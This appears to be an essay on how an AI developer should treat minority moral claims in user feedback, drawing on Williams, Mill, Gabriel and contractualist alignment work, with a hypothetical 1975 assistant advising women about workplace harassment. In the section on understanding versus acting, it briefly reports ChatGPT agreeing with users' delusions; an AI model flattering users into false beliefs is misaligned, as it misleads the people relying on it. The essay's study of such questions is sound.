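Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that the modern West is unknowingly committing some serious, large-scale wrong. One, an inductive argument, is that nearly every past society did so, often while sincerely believing it was acting rightly. The Romans thought themselves civilized for having given up human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

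The other argument is that a society can be wrong in many ways, including in how it treats animals, prisoners, the very poor and future generations. If a person is 95 percent confident of being right on each of 15 independent questions, the chance of being right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. Williams considers this estimate conservative because the real list is longer and some of the errors are mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

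The arguments show that some serious wrong probably exists, but not what it is. Suppose 1,000 groups each propose a new wrong, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is above 99.99 percent, but a company that picked one at random and acted on it would have a 99 percent chance of being mistaken.

Williams doubts that a society can protect itself by guarding against each possible wrong separately, since precautions against one may cause another, and nobody can guard against a wrong that no one has thought of. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people discover their errors sooner, and enough flexibility to correct them. He would have lawmakers add clauses that end a policy unless people who have lived under it decide to keep it. An AI company could treat its default advice similarly by setting a date on which each contested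 rule must be defended again. The company would then have to reconsider old complaints without having to accept every new one.

### Three ways to understand feedback

Williams writes mainly for fellow moral realists, who think that an act can be wrong whatever people believe about it. If the company shares this view, users' feedback is evidence of what is wrong, and the number of people who hold an opinion matters only as far as it makes the opinion more likely to be true. A sound argument from one woman could outweigh the satisfaction of millions of users, especially if those users lack a relevant concept. But the company would have to judge which arguments are sound, and few people would trust it to do that.

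Moral standards may instead be built from people's views, in which case user feedback helps determine them. In the simplest version of this view, the right standard for a model is whatever most users prefer, and the forty women can't be right until they persuade enough others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects this version. It argues that preferences do not adequately represent human values, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which all relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on.

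On this account, the women's complaint concerns what a good adviser owes to anyone who asks for help, and users' satisfaction can't settle it. If the company adopted its standards before anyone had heard the women, it left out part of the material and should reopen the discussion. But the women might still get nothing, because agreement is required and the supervisors can withhold it.

The jury theorem can apply even to standards that people constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such standards can count as correct answers if the society established them before the vote. But a company can't build its standard from users' clicks and then cite the same clicks as evidence that the standard is correct.

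Feedback can also be seen as part of a fair procedure among people who disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify true ones. In a later work cited by *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", a phrase that suits the forty women's complaint.

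A fair procedure need not follow the majority. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions, since reaching it would take too much time and effort. It mentions several possible goals for such an agreement, including the greatest total benefit and a solution that nobody could reasonably reject. If the goal is total benefit, small gains for millions of users can outweigh a serious loss for forty. If the test is reasonable rejection, the company would compare individual people's objections. A woman's objection to being left to manage the touching may then be stronger than any single user's objection to more assertive advice, however many users object to that advice.

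A fair procedure can still reach the wrong result. In 1974, participants could have listened to the women, thought carefully and endorsed the usual advice. A moral realist would say they were mistaken. Someone who accepts Gabriel's approach could reply that the company had no better authority to impose a different answer, and that the women should be able to raise the matter again.

These views can lead to different default advice, but each requires the company to understand the complaint. The company can't weigh evidence, include a view in a shared standard or treat a claim fairly if it has mistaken the claim for a remark about tone.

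### Understanding, mentioning and acting

A developer can let a moral claim influence a model to different degrees. The table shows what each degree would have meant for the assistant in the summer of 1975, shortly after the speak-out.

| Response | What the assistant does | Who notices a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the concept when a user raises it | Discusses a woman's case as possible sexual harassment if she uses the term or explains the idea | Users who already have the concept or describe it |
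| Mentions it as a contested view | Tells a woman who describes touching that some people consider it a wrong done to her as a worker, while others call it a private matter | Anyone who describes such a case |
| Acts on it by default | Advises her on the assumption that her employer must stop it | Anyone who describes such a case, and the people she then accuses |

The arguments for caution give almost no reason to keep a model from understanding a minority's moral claim. A model can explain a claim accurately even if the claim is mistaken or few people accept it, and explaining it does not impose it on anyone else. Mill mentions that the Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before declaring someone a saint, although it did not have to agree with him. The main risk is that the model will go from understanding a claim to agreeing with it, as ChatGPT did with users' delusions. The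 model should therefore also be able to explain what is wrong with the claim.

Mentioning a claim requires more care, because users have limited attention and an assistant that listed every disputed view would be tedious. It could also mislead people by presenting a refuted claim as an open question. Williams's example is the alleged link between childhood vaccines and autism, which scientists have debunked but many people still believe. Widespread disagreement is therefore not enough to make a claim worth mentioning, and a claim that few people hold may deserve a mention if good reasons support it.

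The company can nevertheless mention a claim on weaker evidence than it would need to act on it, just as it can open an inquiry on weaker evidence. Suppose again that a new default would do as much good if the claim is right as harm if it is wrong, so that the claim's probability p must be above 50 percent. If a mention does a tenth of the good, because some users ignore it, and a hundredth of the harm, because they can reject it, it is worthwhile when

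0.1p > 0.01(1 − p)

or when p is above about 9 percent. These figures are invented. In general, the threshold falls only if replacing a new default with a mention reduces the possible harm by more than it reduces the possible good.

All four arguments for caution apply when a model acts on the claim by default. If the claim is mistaken, the model will give bad advice to people who never raised the matter, and most of them won't know that the advice rests on a disputed view. Mill would allow a person with a new idea only "freedom to point out the way", and thought the power to compel others would corrupt whoever held it. An assistant's advice is much weaker than compulsion, but users can't easily reject an assumption they haven't noticed. A sincere claim that would change the default should therefore meet the same high threshold that protects a model from fake complaints.

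Keeping the old default out of caution also comes with a condition. Mill argued that people may act on an opinion as if it were true only while others are completely free to contradict it. By that standard, the company of 1975 could keep giving the usual advice only if users could challenge it and the company could understand their challenge. The company would not meet this condition if its model treated every objection as a request for a warmer tone.

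The company could have taught its assistant the term in the summer of 1975 and had it mention the women's view soon afterward. It could have made the new advice the default by 1980, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued its guidelines. A woman who wrote in 1976 would have learned that others disputed the usual advice, and could have decided for herself whether to follow it. The assistant would probably still have told a woman who wrote in 1974 to avoid her supervisor.
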